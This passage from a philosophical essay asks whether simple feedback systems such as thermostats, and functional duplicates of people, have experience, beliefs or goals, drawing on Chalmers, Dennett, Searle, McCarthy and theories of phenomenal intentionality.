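Dennett also rejects the idea of zombies, beings that behave just like people but aren't conscious. Flanagan and Polger, in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, defend "conscious inessentialism", the view that any intelligent activity could in principle be done without consciousness. Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, replies that people who say this are not really imagining zombies. A zombie would have to answer questions about what its last thought was like, dread painful experiences and wonder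 why pain hurts so much, so it would need states that represent its own states. Dennett calls such a zombie a "zimbo" and sees no difference between it and a conscious person. He compares imagining a zombie to supposing that we could take away someone's health while leaving every part of the body working perfectly.

The comparison is persuasive only if consciousness, like health, consists in certain things working properly, which believers in zombies deny. But Dennett's view doesn't support attributing experience to a thermostat either. When Flanagan and Polger asked what a luna moth would gain from feeling lust, rather than just detecting the chemicals that trigger mating, Dennett answered that he saw no reason to think luna moths feel lust at all. In his view, pain and lust are so vivid in people because of the competition between responses and the memories and reflections it leaves behind.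 Simple organisms lack the machinery for this, and a thermostat has even less of it than a moth.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The fading qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience) is Chalmers's best-known argument that a functional duplicate of a conscious person would also be conscious.

1. Assume that a robot could have your functional organisation but no experience, because it has silicon chips where you have neurons.
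2. Imagine a series of systems between you and the robot. In each one, a chip replaces one more neuron and does exactly what that neuron did. The organisation stays the same throughout, and so does the behaviour.
3. Since you have experience and the robot has none, experience must either vanish suddenly at some point in the series or fade gradually.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can abolish a whole field of experience. Chalmers says that we know of no such abrupt jumps elsewhere in the laws of nature.
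5. If it fades, consider Joe, who is about halfway along. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and believes that he is seeing them vividly, but he experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He is rational and nothing has impaired his thinking, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences.
6. Both possibilities are implausible, so the robot probably has experience after all.

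Chalmers does not regard this as a proof, because Joe's situation involves no contradiction. But it would be very unlike anything we know about conscious people. John Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might realise with horror that he was going blind while hearing his own voice say that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's head could correspond to this horror, because his remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

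The argument shows at most that the robot has some experience. Chalmers argues that it has the same kind of experience as you by imagining a backup silicon circuit in your head and a switch that transfers control to it. If the two circuits gave rise to different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. You would notice nothing, because flipping the switch would not change your functional organisation.

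### Why the thermostat is not a duplicate

Chalmers defines a functional organisation by a number of components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on each other and on the inputs. The same system has many such organisations, depending on how finely we divide it. At a very coarse level, a brain might count as two components, its left and right hemispheres. His argument requires two systems to match at a level fine enough to determine everything they are disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough in people, and that a coarser level might be too.

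An on-off thermostat's machine table describes everything the thermostat is disposed to do, so any other thermostat with the same table is its functional duplicate. On Chalmers's view, if either thermostat has any experience, the other has the same experience, but this leaves open whether either has any.

"Senses, compares and corrects" describes both the woman with the radiator and the thermostat, but it leaves out her ability to complain about the cold, remember last winter or give up and go to bed. The two are therefore not duplicates at any level of description that covers what she can do. To build a series of systems from her to the thermostat, we would have to remove components instead of replacing them, and she would lose abilities along the way. Chalmers notes that experience also fades when people fall asleep, and that it presumably becomes simpler as we go back through evolution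 from people to trilobites, but function changes in these cases too. A system near the thermostat's end of our series would no longer claim to see bright colours, so it could lose its experience without being mistaken about it, which is the implausible feature of Joe's case.

The nation of China is harder to exclude, because Chalmers extends his argument to it by having people take over from neurons one at a time. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, or a hundred for each of Block's billion people, but Chalmers lets each person do several neurons' jobs and keep written records of each neuron's state. He accepts that one person with enough records could do all the work, and that the system as a whole would then have the experiences. However, the entire state of Block's original robot is a letter on a card, while a brain's state is spread over billions of neurons. Replacing neurons with people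 one by one would not produce that robot, so someone could accept Chalmers's argument and still doubt that the robot has experiences.

### How far down the resemblance has to go

The disagreement about Block's robot depends on how detailed a functional description has to be. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, illustrates this with "Blockhead", a body controlled by an enormous set of spreadsheets instead of a brain. A computer finds the present state of the sense organs in the first column of the open sheet, sends the muscles the signal in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The spreadsheets are a form of machine table, with the open sheet as the current state. The body behaves just as it would with its original brain. Pelczar says that most functionalists deny that such a system must have a mind, because they think the processing between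 input and output matters. He argues that any system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain would have the same mental properties.

Pelczar's view comes closer than most to supporting the claim that a thermostat has mental states, since he also holds that systems with similar inputs and outputs have correspondingly similar mental properties, "if any". Those last two words allow that one of the systems may have no mental properties, so his principle doesn't imply that a thermostat has a faint version of the woman's experience of cold. The similarity is also very slight, since the thermostat matches her only in how one input affects one output, and only while she is attending to the radiator.

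Experience might depend on the chemistry of real neurons, as Block has suggested. This view need not abandon functionalism entirely. *Functionalism's response to the problem of absent qualia* argues that we can give a functional analysis at levels other than thinking, and that any description is functional if it defines a state by its causal relations. If what matters about a neurotransmitter is how it affects other cells, a substance with the same effects might serve as well. The view would exclude thermostats whether the chemistry itself matters or only its effects.

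In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) arrange what experience might depend on into five levels, running from behaviour through computation and internal causal structure to the whole organism and its relations with its environment. Integrated information theory, for example, ties experience to internal causal structure, so on this theory a system could copy a person's inputs and outputs but lack her experience. Chandaria and colleagues build a statistical model from the levels and check that it gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. The check assumes what a sensible result would be, so it is not independent evidence about thermostats. For current large language models, the statistical model's illustrative probabilities of consciousness range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending partly on which level one thinks matters.

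### Whether the silicon replica is conscious

Chalmers's fading qualia argument has not settled whether functional similarity brings similar experience, even for a neuron-by-neuron replica. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports an objection that Block made in 2023. Joe, the person in Chalmers's thought experiment whose neurons have been partly replaced with chips, is out of touch with his own experience, so it is natural to say that something is wrong with him. Chalmers says that Joe functions as well as the original person because they have the same functional organisation, but this assumes that functional organisation determines whether introspection works properly. There are also real patients who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that Joe, unlike these patients, is fully rational.

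Mogensen himself replies that Joe may not have a faded experience at all. Suppose we gradually replace the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. It eventually becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of someone else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of brain activity, it will eventually become unclear whether what is left counts as brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. He therefore never mistakes a dull experience for a bright one.

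Mogensen offers a different comparison for philosophers who think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until no sentence is left, but the socks it describes do not get any duller. In the same way, an experience could keep its content until the brain activity carrying it was too degraded to carry anything.

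This reply implies that there could be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen also has to explain what happens if we replace all the neurons that deal with vision before any others. Joe would seemingly still hear the crowd but have no visual experience, and so be badly mistaken about what he was experiencing. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that brain activity supports an experience of sound only as part of a larger pattern that makes up the person's whole experience. This assumption is disputed but not absurd, and it is enough to show that one can reject Chalmers's conclusion without accepting that anyone could be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

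### Workspaces and thoughts about thoughts

Many scientists and philosophers think that experience consists in a function, but a more demanding one than correcting errors. On global workspace theories, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly unconsciously, and compete for access to a system with limited capacity. Whatever gains access becomes available to the rest of the brain, so the person can remember it, talk about it or use it in planning. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett insists that this availability is consciousness itself rather than its cause, in the same way that being widely known is what it is to be famous.

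When the woman feels cold, she can use this information to adjust the radiator, choose a jumper or explain why she is in a bad mood. The thermostat's reading goes to only one switch. We could also send it to a display, a phone and a memory chip, so that several devices receive it. A workspace theorist could answer that nothing competes with the reading for access, and that none of these devices combines it with other information to do anything new. This seems right, but researchers developed the theories to explain human brains, and it is unclear how much competition or how many receivers a very different system would need for experience.

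According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if the person is aware of being in it, usually by having a thought about it. The woman is aware that she feels cold. The thermostat's reading is about the temperature, not the thermostat's own states, and McCarthy credited the thermostat with three beliefs but none about those beliefs. Some thermostats do have a state that indicates something about another of their states, such as a warning light that comes on when the sensor fails. But the light does not represent the thermostat as sensing cold, and it is no more a thought than the reading is.

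A requirement of this kind may exclude too many animals. Many probably have no thoughts about their own mental states, but it seems rash to conclude that they feel nothing. Dennett partly accepts this consequence, saying that most mammals, unlike people, do not find sex sexy or wonder why pain has to hurt.

Some theories that identify experience with a function are less demanding. *Function and Phenomenology* suggests that experience is a set of processes that represent information from several senses, make distinctions and use the results to control behaviour. A thermostat comes fairly close to fitting this description, except that it has only one kind of sensor. The essay recommends staying agnostic about simpler systems, because judging them by their similarity to us might mislead us about what consciousness is. So a functional theory of experience excludes thermostats only if it specifies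 a function they lack.

### Three systems compared

The table applies each view to a thermostat, a nation organised to copy a person, and a silicon replica of a person's brain. "No verdict" means the view does not imply an answer.

| What experience depends on | Thermostat | Nation of China | Silicon replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right biology | No | No | No |
| Matching a conscious system neuron by neuron | No verdict | Yes, if people take over from neurons | Yes |
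| Having states that do everything pain and other feelings do | No verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Having the same inputs and outputs as a conscious brain | No verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Having a global workspace | No | Yes, if its organisation includes one | Yes |
| Having thoughts about one's own mental states | No | Yes | Yes |

Block's position is a little weaker than the first row suggests, since in 1978 he claimed only that we should doubt whether the nation has experience.

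None of these views implies that the thermostat is conscious, although they disagree about nearly everything else. This is good evidence that the argument from resemblance fails, because we can reject it without deciding which theory is true. The thermostat might still have experience, since three of the rows leave that open and there might be a theory on which very simple systems have some. But accepting that theory would require a reason other than the fact that thermostats and people both correct errors.

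The same reply is much weaker when applied to the nation or the replica. Both have far more in common with a person than just a feedback loop, and most of the views in the table imply that they have experience. Anyone who denies that they do has to argue for a particular theory, such as one that requires biology, and answer Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement.

Animals fall between these cases. A foraging insect does much more than a thermostat but is nowhere near a duplicate of a person. Peter Carruthers, who identifies experience with the global broadcasting of information, argues that there may be no definite answer to whether a given animal's brain is organised this way. If he is right, there may also be no definite answer to whether some animals have experience.

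## The view that nothing has beliefs or goals without consciousness

Some philosophers hold that a state can be about something, or aim at something, only if it is conscious or suitably connected to consciousness. On this view, we were wrong to ask earlier whether a thermostat has beliefs without first deciding whether it feels anything. These philosophers would say that a thermostat that feels nothing also believes and wants nothing, and that better sensors or more complicated wiring would change this only if they gave it experience.

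### Searle and McCarthy on the thermostat

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, cited McCarthy's remark about thermostats as an example of what was wrong with research on artificial intelligence. He asked readers to consider what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Such beliefs, he said, have content that the world can match or fail to match, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. Searle thought it obvious that a thermostat, like a liver or a telephone, has no such beliefs. He added that if McCarthy were right, the mind would be everywhere, and we could never learn from AI research what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

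Some items on Searle's list are too strict as requirements for belief. A dog presumably believes that there is food in its bowl without being capable of superstition, and Searle accepts that animals have intentional states. If we remove the items that would exclude dogs, the remaining requirements are mostly that beliefs can be true or false and can be held more or less firmly. A machine that stored a probability for each of its readings might meet them. Only the nervous and anxious beliefs clearly require feeling, and most beliefs are neither.

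In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never meant that all machinery, including telephones and light switches, has beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, we might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. A child who has never heard of a bimetallic strip still knows what being fooled means, and will correctly predict what the furnace does.

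The description of the candle is useful, but Searle did not object to useful descriptions. He pointed out that people also say a door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", and he thought this did not show that doors know anything.

McCarthy also used his comparison of thermostats with 0 and 1 against Searle. The comparison fits McCarthy's criteria for belief rather well, since a thermostat with one belief at a time is trivially consistent, just as an empty box trivially contains no two marbles of different colours. But we count 0 as a number because it obeys the same laws of addition and multiplication as other numbers. Searle objected that a thermostat's state is a different kind of thing from a belief, and the comparison assumes that it is the same kind.

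### The Chinese room and the thermostat

Searle's main argument concerned computer programs. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the replies. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand them either.

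Critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. McCarthy called this man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agreed that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but thought Jekyll might if it met certain other conditions for understanding.

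An ordinary thermostat doesn't run a program, and its metal strip bends because the room is warm, however anyone interprets the bend. Searle's discussion of robots is therefore more relevant. He imagined the man inside a robot, receiving some symbols from a camera and producing others that move its arms and legs. The man doesn't know this, and Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states. We could similarly imagine a man inside a thermostat who pulls a lever whenever a light comes on, without knowing that the light indicates cold or that the lever controls a furnace.

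That man has no belief about the temperature, but McCarthy ascribed the belief to the whole device. Searle's reply about memorising the rules doesn't help here, because nobody can memorise a sensor or a furnace. His argument works better against the claim that running a program is enough for understanding than against the claim that a feedback system has beliefs.

Searle said in 1980 that intentionality depends on the causal powers of the brain, much as photosynthesis depends on a certain chemistry, and he allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have intentionality too. He did not say that thermostats lack beliefs because they lack consciousness. In 1979 he had written that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states, but he admitted that he didn't know how to demonstrate this.

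### Intrinsic, derived and "as if" intentionality

In later work Searle distinguished three ways of talking about intentional states, which he illustrated with thirst. When a man says he is thirsty, he describes a state that really is directed at drinking. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Someone who says his lawn is thirsty means only that the lawn is behaving somewhat as if it wanted water. Searle did not count this "as if" intentionality as intentionality.

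Two of these descriptions apply to a thermostat. The number 20 on its dial refers to a temperature in the way that the French sentence refers to thirst. Saying that the thermostat thinks the room is cold is like the remark about the lawn. Searle had already suggested that we find it natural to describe our tools as if they had purposes because they are extensions of our own purposes.

Searle's classification doesn't prove that thermostats lack beliefs, because someone still has to decide which category a thermostat's reading belongs in. Dennett would say that a person is only a very elaborate case of what Searle calls "as if" intentionality. To resist this, Searle needs a feature relevant to aboutness that people have and lawns lack. Consciousness is a much better candidate than being biological, since lawns are biological too.

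### Unconscious beliefs

Around 1990, Searle produced the argument that he had lacked in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version.

1. Every intentional state represents its object in some particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. Someone can believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man.
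2. Only a state that is conscious, or is a disposition to have conscious states, has an aspectual shape.
3. So every intentional state is conscious or is a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle's connection principle holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France because she is disposed to think so consciously. Nothing could make a thermostat think consciously that the room is cold, so on this view its reading isn't an unconscious belief.

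The argument depends on its second step. The temperature of the air is roughly the average energy of its moving molecules, so a thermostat's strip responds to both, and nothing in the device favours one way of representing it over the other. A person, however, can believe that the room is warm and have no opinion about molecules. Searle thinks that no physical or functional fact could account for this difference. But her belief about warmth makes her open a window, while a belief about molecules might only help her in a physics exam. Functionalists can distinguish the two beliefs by such differences in their effects, without mentioning experience. On their account, the thermostat lacks an aspectual shape because it does so little with its reading.

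Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no account of what makes a state potentially conscious leaves Searle's principle both plausible and strong enough to matter. The difficulty is deciding which changes to a system we may imagine when we ask whether its states could become conscious. If an injury permanently keeps a man's belief out of consciousness, and we may not imagine any change to his brain, the principle implies that he no longer has the belief, even if it still guides what he does. But if we may imagine new connections, almost any state in the brain could become conscious. So could the thermostat's reading, since we could wire its sensor into someone's nervous system and make her feel cold.

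Other critics deny that a disposition to have conscious thoughts is enough for belief. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Christopher Peacocke, a man sincerely thinks that he isn't sexist but obviously treats women badly. Judging by how he acts, most of us would say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs.

Galen Strawson takes a stricter view of standing beliefs, which people keep while asleep or thinking of something else. "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state," he writes. On his view, the sleeping woman is merely disposed to be in such states later. This position is consistent and removes the apparent counterexample. It also implies that nothing going on in her at night is about Paris, so she is more like the thermostat than most people would expect.

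Unconscious processing is harder for this view to accommodate. Psychologists explain how people understand a sentence partly by supposing that the brain represents its grammatical structure, but nobody can become conscious of that representation. Experiments on movements that people correct without noticing raise the same problem for vision. Searle held that such processes are not intentional, and accepted that this put him in conflict with cognitive science. Some who agree with him see less of a conflict. They point out that everyone accepts that these states track things in the world and guide behaviour, and that it is useful to treat them as representations. The remaining dispute is over whether they really are intentional.

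### Experience and what a thought is about

Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend the importance of consciousness without relying on Searle's principle. They argue against "separatism", the common view that experience and aboutness are independent.

Horgan and Tienson ask you to imagine a creature about which you know only that its experience has been exactly like yours throughout its life. It might be a brain in a vat. When you see a picture hanging crooked, the creature has the same experience, whether or not there is a picture in front of it. For that experience to be accurate, there would have to be a crooked picture there. The creature might then seem to fetch a level and find that an uneven wall had misled it. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience by itself determines what would make it accurate. They also argue that the creature must share many of your beliefs.

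They think conscious thoughts also have a feel of their own. Their example is the sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which sounds like nonsense until you notice that "dog" can be a verb. The sounds stay the same, but hearing them with understanding is a different experience. Strawson makes a similar point about an English speaker and a French speaker who listen to the same news broadcast in French.

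If all this is right, experience is enough for a good deal of aboutness, but it doesn't follow that aboutness requires experience. A creature could have thoughts because of what it experiences, while a machine has beliefs for some other reason. To show that the machine has no beliefs, we need an argument that only experience could produce aboutness.

The usual argument for this view starts from how precise thoughts are. When you think that rabbits have tails, you are thinking about rabbits and not about collections of undetached rabbit parts. But whenever a rabbit is in front of you, so is a collection of undetached rabbit parts. A Martian who knew every physical fact about you and your surroundings apparently couldn't tell which you had in mind. You can tell, though, because the two thoughts feel different. So experience must determine which one you are thinking about, because the physical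 facts don't.

The view that goals require consciousness offers an attractive explanation of why we couldn't say whether a thermostat's goal was a warm room or a warm sensor. Dennett's solution was to add senses and abilities to the thermostat until only one interpretation was practical. A defender of phenomenal intentionality, the view that aboutness ultimately comes from experience, can reply that these additions make the rival interpretations more complicated without ruling them out.

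This argument has two difficulties. If the physical facts leave your thought undecided and your experience decides it, the physical facts can't determine your experience either. So, as Adam Pautz has objected, the argument works only for someone willing to reject physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle everything. It is also doubtful that experience is precise enough to decide what you are thinking. Robert Wilson reports thinking that George Bush was president while picturing one of Bush's speeches, then having the same thought after a short break with nothing Bush-like in his experience. A woman with a fever may feel cold in a warm room, and her feeling doesn't seem to settle whether it misrepresents the room or correctly represents that something is wrong with her body. This is much the same problem as with the lamp and the sensor.

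Kriegel gives another reason for tying aboutness to experience. People can think about Bigfoot, who doesn't exist, and he argues that nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist. He concludes that thinking about a thing is a way for the thinker to be, not a relation to the thing, and he thinks the best candidate for this way of being is an experience. The argument may explain how somebody can want something that never happens. But a heater can also have a set point that the room never reaches. Having a set point is less than wanting, but it doesn't require a relation to a temperature that never occurs either.

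Defenders of phenomenal intentionality also disagree about whether experience has the only kind of aboutness. According to Kriegel (2013), Strawson sometimes seems to hold that it does, and Brentano probably held this too. Most defenders allow other kinds that derive from the aboutness of experience. Kriegel himself holds that an unconscious state is about something if a conscious ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to it. On this view, a thermostat's reading might have derived content if the ideal interpreter would say that it is about the room, although the experience behind that content would belong to the interpreter.

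### Serving a purpose and having one

Feedback systems are also said to have goals. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the purpose of the people who fired it. Feedback explains how the torpedo carries out that purpose, but Jonas thought it gave us no reason to think the torpedo had a purpose of its own.

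In his view, the cyberneticians had noticed that animals perceive and move, and had built machines to match, but had left out emotion. An animal chases the prey it perceives because it is hungry, and its hunger is the felt form of a need that every living thing has. An organism has to keep taking in material to go on existing, so how things turn out matters to it.

*Projection or encounter* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) reconstructs the wider case that Jonas built around this idea. Jonas held that natural scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a matter of method, not because they have discovered that there are none. He also argued that anyone who denies that purposes exist contradicts himself, because he has the purpose of persuading somebody. Jonas thought it would be strange, given evolution, if people were the only animals with purposes. He used metabolism as the criterion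 for which things have purposes.

The distinction between serving a purpose and having one is sound, but something can do both. A waiter serves the restaurant's purposes and has his own. So a torpedo's serving its crew doesn't show that it has no goal, and the argument has to rest on need. Some robots have something like a need. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has to find its charging dock before its battery runs out. Jonas could answer that the owner can recharge a robot with a flat battery, whereas nobody can revive an animal that has starved to death. This difference is real, but it isn't obvious why only the risk of irreversible failure should give rise to goals.

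An organism can also need something without feeling the need. A lawn needs water, and a person can need a vitamin for months without feeling anything. If need alone is enough for having a purpose, then plants and bacteria have purposes, and Jonas has not shown that purpose requires experience. If the need must be felt, we can't tell from metabolism which organisms have purposes. Jonas avoided this problem by supposing that even the simplest organisms have some trace of inner life. Those of us who find this hard to believe have to choose whether purpose requires felt need or only need.

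### Whether wanting requires pleasure

The hedonic theory of desire connects goals with feeling more exactly. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini state it, an agent desires something if and only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that thing seems to be so. We might add a disposition to feel displeasure when it seems not to be so. On this theory, a thermostat that feels nothing has no desires, however reliably it turns on the heat.

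The theory captures a link between desire and pleasure that purely behavioural accounts leave out. A man who goes to the dentist every six months may have no desire to be there, and his lack of pleasure on arriving is good evidence that he does not. But he wants healthy teeth, and he would be glad to learn he has them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act out of duty alone, wanting to keep a promise but taking no pleasure in keeping it. A more ordinary case is a depressed woman who can no longer enjoy anything but still wants her children to eat, and gets up every morning to feed them. A defender of the theory could reply that she would feel worse if they went hungry, or that she would be pleased to see them eat if she were well. The second reply weakens the theory considerably, because it bases a desire she has now on feelings she can't currently have.

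The theory also seems to count too many things as desires. Someone may be disposed to enjoy hearing a particular song on the radio without ever having wanted to hear it. When we are pleased to get what we wanted, it is natural to think we are pleased because we wanted it. If so, pleasure is one of the effects of desire in creatures like us, and other creatures could have desires without it.

Eric Schwitzgebel takes a more flexible view, on which believing something means having a group of dispositions to act, draw conclusions and have experiences. Something with many but not all of these dispositions, such as a machine that behaved and reasoned like a person but felt nothing, would be a borderline believer. A thermostat presumably would not be even a borderline believer, because it also lacks nearly all the dispositions to act and draw conclusions.

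### Whether ordinary concepts require consciousness

The view might be true simply because of what people mean by "believe" and "want". Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested something close to this in *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), using corporations, which seem to have plans but no feelings. They asked people to rate how natural sentences about an imaginary company, Acme, sounded on a seven-point scale. Some sentences said that Acme believed, wanted or intended something, such as to change its image. Others said that it was having an experience, such as excruciating pain. People found the first sort natural and most of the second sort odd, with pain and depression near the bottom of the scale.

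Knobe and Prinz also found that saying a company is "feeling upset" about something sounded worse than saying it is "upset" about it. They concluded that people rely mainly on behaviour and function when they ascribe beliefs and intentions, but on something else, such as having the right kind of body, when they ascribe experience.

Later researchers disputed this reading. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery pointed out that companies also behave and function very differently from people. Companies don't show pain as people do, for example, so people might deny that companies feel pain purely because of how they function. Adam Arico noticed that the sentences with "feeling" often didn't say what the company was upset about, and found that they sounded more natural once he added context. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian reported that reluctance to ascribe experience to groups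 depends partly on culture.

The most important objection here comes from Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols. They found evidence that people who accept sentences about what a group thinks or feels often have its members in mind. Someone who says that Acme wants a new image may mean that its directors want one, and the directors are conscious. If so, the experiments don't show that people ascribe wants to things without consciousness.

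A machine avoids this problem, since it has no conscious members. Sytsma and Machery described a simple robot that could pick out coloured boxes and react to an electric shock. Most people without philosophical training agreed that it saw red but denied that it felt pain. This suggests that ordinary talk of seeing doesn't require experience, at least as philosophers understand the term. Saying the same of believing is a further step, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues take cautiously for large language models in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They argue that ordinary talk gives some support for ascribing beliefs and desires to these systems, and much less for ascribing consciousness.

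Even perfect evidence about how people use the word "belief" would not refute Searle or Horgan and Tienson, because common usage can be mistaken. People once classed whales as fish, and biologists were right to correct them. If experience is what makes a belief be about anything, then people who ascribe beliefs to robots are wrong, however many of them do it.

### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" so that both sides can describe a machine without first settling their disagreement. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as believing something, and quasi-desires work in the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers defines only the new term, which leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief.

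Chalmers acknowledges that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. If the Roomba has a map, we can interpret it as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space and as desiring to cover that space. If someone puts a sofa in its way, we can say that it quasi-believes the floor there is clear until it bumps into the sofa. Searle could accept all of this, because none of it requires the Roomba to have mental states.

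Congdon thinks the prefix "quasi-" applies so easily that it settles very little. ELIZA, a basic chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and he thinks it differs from a modern language model in more than degree. He eventually wants to know whether a system has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That is reasonable, but the term isn't defective for leaving the question open. The definition doesn't establish that a vacuum cleaner has *only* quasi-beliefs, and it would be a misuse to treat it as if it did.

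McCarthy and Searle could both say that the thermostat quasi-believes the room is cold, that the candle gives it a false quasi-belief, and that it doesn't consciously think anything. They also expect the same behavior from it. If they disagree only about which of these facts should be called "belief", they could end the dispute by dividing the word in two, as Chalmers did with his deflationary and inflationary concepts.

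A new word would not resolve the dispute, because McCarthy would still disagree with Horgan and Tienson about people. In some notes on Searle, McCarthy (1986) wrote that we use everyday mental notions to ascribe a structure we infer from behaviour, and that these notions don't depend on knowing about neurons. He expected a person's language and behaviour, like his cryptogram, to have practically only one good interpretation. Horgan and Tienson think that no amount of such evidence could settle what a person is thinking about unless we also take account of her experience.

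Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without being sure that they were conscious. If the aliens then signed a treaty with us and kept to it for a century, and we somehow learned that they had never experienced anything, McCarthy would have no reason to change his mind about what they believed when they signed. A strict defender of phenomenal intentionality would have to say that, apart from our interpretation, there had never been a fact about what they were agreeing to.

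## The view that feedback systems already have experience

One argument that a thermostat has no beliefs assumes that it feels nothing, which some theorists dispute. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat might have very simple experience because it processes information. The neuroscientist Mark Solms and his colleagues trace feeling to how an organism looks after its own needs. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, experience depends on causal loops inside a system. These theories differ on which devices are likely to have experience, so an argument for one theory may not support the others.

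### What is it like to be a thermostat?

Dan Lloyd proposed small artificial neural networks as models of conscious experience. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers argues that, by Lloyd's own reasoning, a thermostat would be an equally good model. Both the networks and the thermostat take an input, transform it in a simple way and produce an output. If a network with five units can model experience, it seems arbitrary to reject a device with one. Lloyd required a model to make some of the distinctions that we do. His example, a network called NETtalk, distinguishes the sounds of English. A thermostat also meets this requirement, because it distinguishes hot from cold.

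Lloyd also thought it important that a network can hold several pieces of information in the same units at once. A thermostat can't do this, but Chalmers doubts that the simplest experiences require it. He imagines an injured creature that has lost every sensory distinction except hot and cold, and thinks it would still experience something.

The argument so far depends on Lloyd's approach, which Chalmers doesn't accept. But he also asks what a system must be able to do to have experiences. Reporting them can't be necessary, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they can't report. Thinking about them also seems too much to require, since we can experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about them. Appealing to complexity doesn't help unless someone says what the complexity makes possible. Human colour vision seems to depend essentially on the brain making distinctions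 and using them to control behaviour. Very simple systems do that too, so Chalmers finds it "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

This is a good argument against the view that experience requires speech or introspection, but a much weaker argument that thermostats feel anything. Experience might require several abilities without requiring any particular one, just as a company can survive the loss of any one employee but not the loss of all of them. Chalmers also refers to making information available to "the overall system", which in a thermostat is just a switch.

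Chalmers does not claim that thermostats are conscious, or that they would explain consciousness if they were. Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and only models it. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that NETtalk models experience than that it has experience, because a model should explain what it models. The network might explain how a system makes distinctions and acts on them, but not why doing so should feel like anything.

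### Information with two aspects

Chalmers's more general reason for taking the thermostat seriously is his speculation that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. For example, the human visual system analyses light along three axes, and the colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity. The processing and the experience share the same structure of differences, and Chalmers suggests that a basic law of nature connects the two. Such a law would fit his fading qualia argument, since systems with the same organisation embody the same information. It would also suggest that a mouse has simpler experience than a person, and that a thermostat might have the simplest experience possible.

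He leaves open whether the law covers all information. If it does, experience is almost everywhere. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* quotes him as saying that if thermostats have experience, experience probably exists wherever there is causal interaction. He adds that anyone who finds this crazy "at least owes us an account" of why.

One answer is that all our evidence for the law comes from information that people can report and act on. That evidence gives us no reason to expect an experiential aspect in information that nobody can report, such as a thermostat's. This answer shows only that the colour example doesn't support the idea, not that the idea is crazy.

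Even if Chalmers is right, the thermostat's goal has very little to do with whether it has experience. A mercury thermometer carries at least as much information about the temperature but doesn't regulate it, so it should also have some simple experience. Nothing in the law suggests that the thermostat would feel cold or want to be warmer. It has a few distinct states, so it would have at most a few experiences, which would differ from one another as the states do.

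### Feeling as a guide to needs

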